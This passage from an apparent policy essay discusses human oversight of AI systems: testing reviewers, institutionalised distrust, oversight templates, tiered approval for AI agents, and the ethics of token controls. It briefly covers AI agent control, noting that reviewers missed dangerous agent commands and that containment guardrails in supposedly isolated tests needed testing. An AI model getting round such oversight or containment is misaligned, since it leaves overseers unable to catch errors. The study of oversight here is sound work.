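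The agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, however accurate the algorithm is. It would then ask how much discretion the decision requires and whether the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes. The agency could leave decisions that need little discretion largely to a trustworthy algorithm. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them. The experiments would start with lay people, who are cheaper to recruit, and then test practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would keep monitoring after adoption, for example to see whether overrides differ by race.

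The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments report how they intend to use it, and the council discusses the report in public and then votes.

The evidence on reviewers supports testing the actual combination of people and algorithm. The same people using the same interface can improve on an AI system's results when identifying birds and worsen them when spotting fake hotel reviews, so no general rule can replace a test. But a laboratory test may not predict performance under a normal workload. The best evidence about Allegheny County's staff came from a fault that appeared after the tool was in use.

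Testing also delays good tools. If DocBot would prevent ten deaths a year, a six-month delay would lead to about five preventable deaths. Public approval can't show whether a safeguard works, since Happyville's residents would vote to remove a harmless contaminant. A vote is better suited to questions of value, such as whether police should use facial recognition at all. Voters can also consider the test results, but their votes can't change what reviewers can detect.

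### Designing for distrust

Johann Laux, one of the co-authors of the analysis of Article 14, proposes "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Democracies don't rely on officials being honest and competent, but use courts and elections to limit the damage if they aren't. Laux applies this approach to the people who oversee AI. As the EDPS summarises the proposal, it has six principles:

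- organisations justify using the system;
- overseers serve limited terms or rotate;
- several people or bodies share decisions;
- each body has a narrow mandate;
- people can challenge the results in court;
- organisations disclose how oversight works, including the results of tests.

Rotating auditors makes sense because they may become too friendly with the organisation they audit, but it makes less sense to rotate front-line reviewers, whose experience seems to have helped in Allegheny County. Sharing decisions helps only if people judge independently and feel responsible. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring process, they found a risk that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other.

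The EDPS warns that the approach may fail if an organisation's norms are biased. More reviewers would not have fixed Robodebt if they had all worked towards the same target for debt notices. Laux acknowledges that institutionalised distrust cannot guarantee safe systems. Its most valuable parts are the right to go to court and the disclosure of test results, because they do not depend on the organisation's goodwill.

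### Conditions and checklists

The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out (power to intervene, relevant knowledge, self-control and the right intentions) help to explain why a particular reviewer fails, but they don't specify how much knowledge or self-control is enough. The programmers who reviewed an agent's code had full power to change it but failed to fix most of the silent defects.

Gaube and colleagues turn similar ideas into a template that an organisation can fill in, with three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer looks for declining performance across many scans, and a compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. Each layer has five preconditions: the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act, and have a workable action available in time.

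If any of the five preconditions fails, that can prevent a correction. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Making one of them perfect raises this only to about 66%. A clearer screen may therefore help little if the doctor still lacks time or authority.

Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them identify gaps and unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. A completed template could become another reassuring document, like the hospital's record of signatures, so organisations should use it to decide what to test.

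### Time, evidence and fewer approvals

Reviewers who have seconds for each decision can't examine much. The EDPS gives the example of social media moderators, who must judge disturbing material that quickly, often without psychological support. A minimum review time would help, but it would be expensive if it applied to every decision.

Suppose BetterTogether's doctors have 100 hours to review 10,000 plans. They can spend 36 seconds on every plan, or six minutes on each of the 1,000 judged riskiest. Say they catch 20% of the errors in the plans they review at the faster pace and 50% at the slower one. If those 1,000 plans contain 60% of all errors, the slower review catches 30% of all errors and is the better choice. If they contain only 30%, it catches 15%, and the hospital would do better to check every plan quickly. Reviewing fewer plans therefore helps only if the hospital can tell which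 ones are risky.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend three levels of control for AI agents. Low-risk actions could run automatically, medium-risk actions would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk actions would need independent verification. Claude Code's users seem to think harder about the agent's plans than about its individual requests, which gives some support for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. The independent verification also matters, because people missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

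Kasneci and Kasneci also propose showing reviewers the exact passages that support a claim, separating evidence from inference, and revealing conflicting sources. This gives reviewers something to check, whereas a fluent explanation may only make a wrong answer more convincing. They suggest that reviewers justify decisions in their own words, which makes unthinking approval harder, but a reviewer can paste the same sentence every time or ask a chatbot to write it.

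Publishing catch rates and false override rates would let patients and regulators compare hospitals on results rather than on whether someone signed off. The figures should separate lethal errors from minor ones. They should also come from similar tests, or hospitals that set harder tests will look worse.

### Who pays, and what they could game

| Measure | Who mainly pays | How someone could game it | Possible remedy |
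|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before adoption | The agency, and people waiting for a better tool | Test fresh reviewers on easy cases | Repeat the test under normal workloads |
| Minimum review time | The hospital, and patients who wait longer | Leave a plan open without reading it | Plant errors and count the catches |
| Access to evidence | The developer | Show only evidence that supports the output | Require conflicting evidence as well |
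| Fewer approvals | People harmed by errors in unreviewed cases | Label risky actions as routine, or split them into small steps | Audit a random sample of unreviewed cases |
| Published catch and override rates | The hospital and outside testers | Plant obvious errors | Let outsiders choose the errors |

The organisation that pays for review often isn't the one harmed by missed errors. A hospital saves money when its doctors approve AI recommendations quickly, but missed errors harm patients, few of whom can trace an injury to a careless approval. Voluntary measures are therefore likely to be weakest where review is expensive and errors are hard to see.

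Mandatory measures can overburden small organisations. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act replaced organisations' duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to take measures to support their learning. The European Union justified this partly by the burden on smaller companies. Similarly, a small clinic can't afford its own trial of DocBot. The developer could pay someone else to run a shared trial across many clinics. Each clinic would still need its own check because doctors' workloads differ, but this could be a cheaper one with planted errors.

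### Responding to unwarranted fear

When a system is safe but people fear it, an organisation should first make the evidence available. Companies should count incidents using the same severity threshold and report them with a measure of use, such as miles driven, which American crash reports leave out. Reporting rules should bind every company, since one that reports honestly when others don't may only frighten its customers. Independent researchers should be able to check the raw records, as they did with Waymo's.

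Gradual deployment produces evidence while limiting harm. By the rule of three, the failure rate after *n* uses without a serious failure could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the next stage has *g* times as many uses, the number of failures to expect in that stage could be as high as

(g × n) × (3 ÷ n) = 3g

So whatever the size of the trial, a next stage twice as large could produce up to about six serious failures, and one ten times as large up to about 30. An organisation that was watching closely would stop well before the thirtieth failure, but a clean trial still doesn't justify a sudden large expansion.

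A right of appeal gives people some control of their own, and they may know facts that the system lacks. The EDPS recommends clear explanations, ways to report suspected errors and feedback on what changed as a result. Appeals don't reliably protect people who are too ill or busy to use them, or who never learn that a decision was wrong, so agencies also need to check decisions that nobody appeals.

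Some people will remain afraid after seeing good evidence. They may distrust its source or want a person in charge for reasons other than safety. Where it is affordable, letting them choose to have a human decide respects that preference, as long as they know if that carries more risk.

### Is it legitimate to offer token control?

An organisation could also persuade more people to accept an AI tool by giving them a token control, one that changes little or nothing. The argument for this is that people often reject tools that are better than the alternative. Suppose doctors are wrong 20% of the time and DocBot 10%. If 40% of 1,000 patients accept DocBot and the rest see doctors, there are 160 errors. If adding a "patient preferences" slider that has no effect on DocBot's plans raises acceptance to 80%, errors fall to 120.

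The usual argument against deception, that people will find out, will sometimes fail if it depends only on backlash. If exposure cut acceptance to 10%, there would be 190 errors a year, 30 more than if the hospital had never offered the slider. But if the hospital had kept its secret for three years, the backlash would have to last more than four years to cancel out the errors avoided. This calculation leaves out any backlash that spreads to honest hospitals.

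A better objection is that the patients did not agree to what they got. They accepted DocBot because the hospital deliberately led them to believe they could influence it. The hospital also can't count a fake override as human oversight of a high-risk system, because Article 14 requires that oversight to be effective.

Deception may also be unnecessary, since even a very small real control made people more willing to use an algorithm in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. An organisation can legitimately offer such a control if it describes the control accurately, separate evidence supports the tool's safety, and the control does not make results much worse. A useful test is whether people would still accept the tool if they knew exactly what the control could change. The organisation also shouldn't use a small control to shift blame, as a car company might if it gave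 passengers a stop button and then held them responsible for crashes.

### Choosing a response

As before, "high" and "low" safety are relative to the obvious alternative.

| Perceived control | Measured safety | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Keep the system, and test again after updates or changes in workload. Find out whether people trust it for reasons that would reveal a decline. |
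| High | Low | Tell people what the control does and doesn't do. Stop expanding, then fix the system or withdraw it. Add a reviewer only if tests show that review reduces harm. |
| Low | High | Publish comparable results and let outsiders check them. Offer appeals and honest choices. Avoid adding controls that make the system less safe. |
| Low | Low | Restrict or withdraw the system. Don't try to reassure people until it is safer. |
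| High or low | Not yet known | Tell people that safety is unproven. Limit use to small groups and reversible decisions, and set in advance what evidence would justify expansion and by what date. |

When safety is unknown, high perceived control is more worrying than low perceived control, because people who feel protected don't press for measurements. The deadline in the last row is meant to replace that pressure. If the organisation has no adequate evidence by then, it should stop, or explain publicly why continuing is better than the alternative. A hospital without any specialists might reasonably try DocBot sooner than one with excellent specialists.

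Some harms are so severe that an organisation can't wait for them to happen to learn how often they occur. It has to rely on evidence from before any accident, such as outside tests of what the system can do and of the barriers meant to contain it. Gaube and colleagues note that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting AI agents in real time, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. Anthropic's supposedly isolated security tests showed that those guardrails need testing too.
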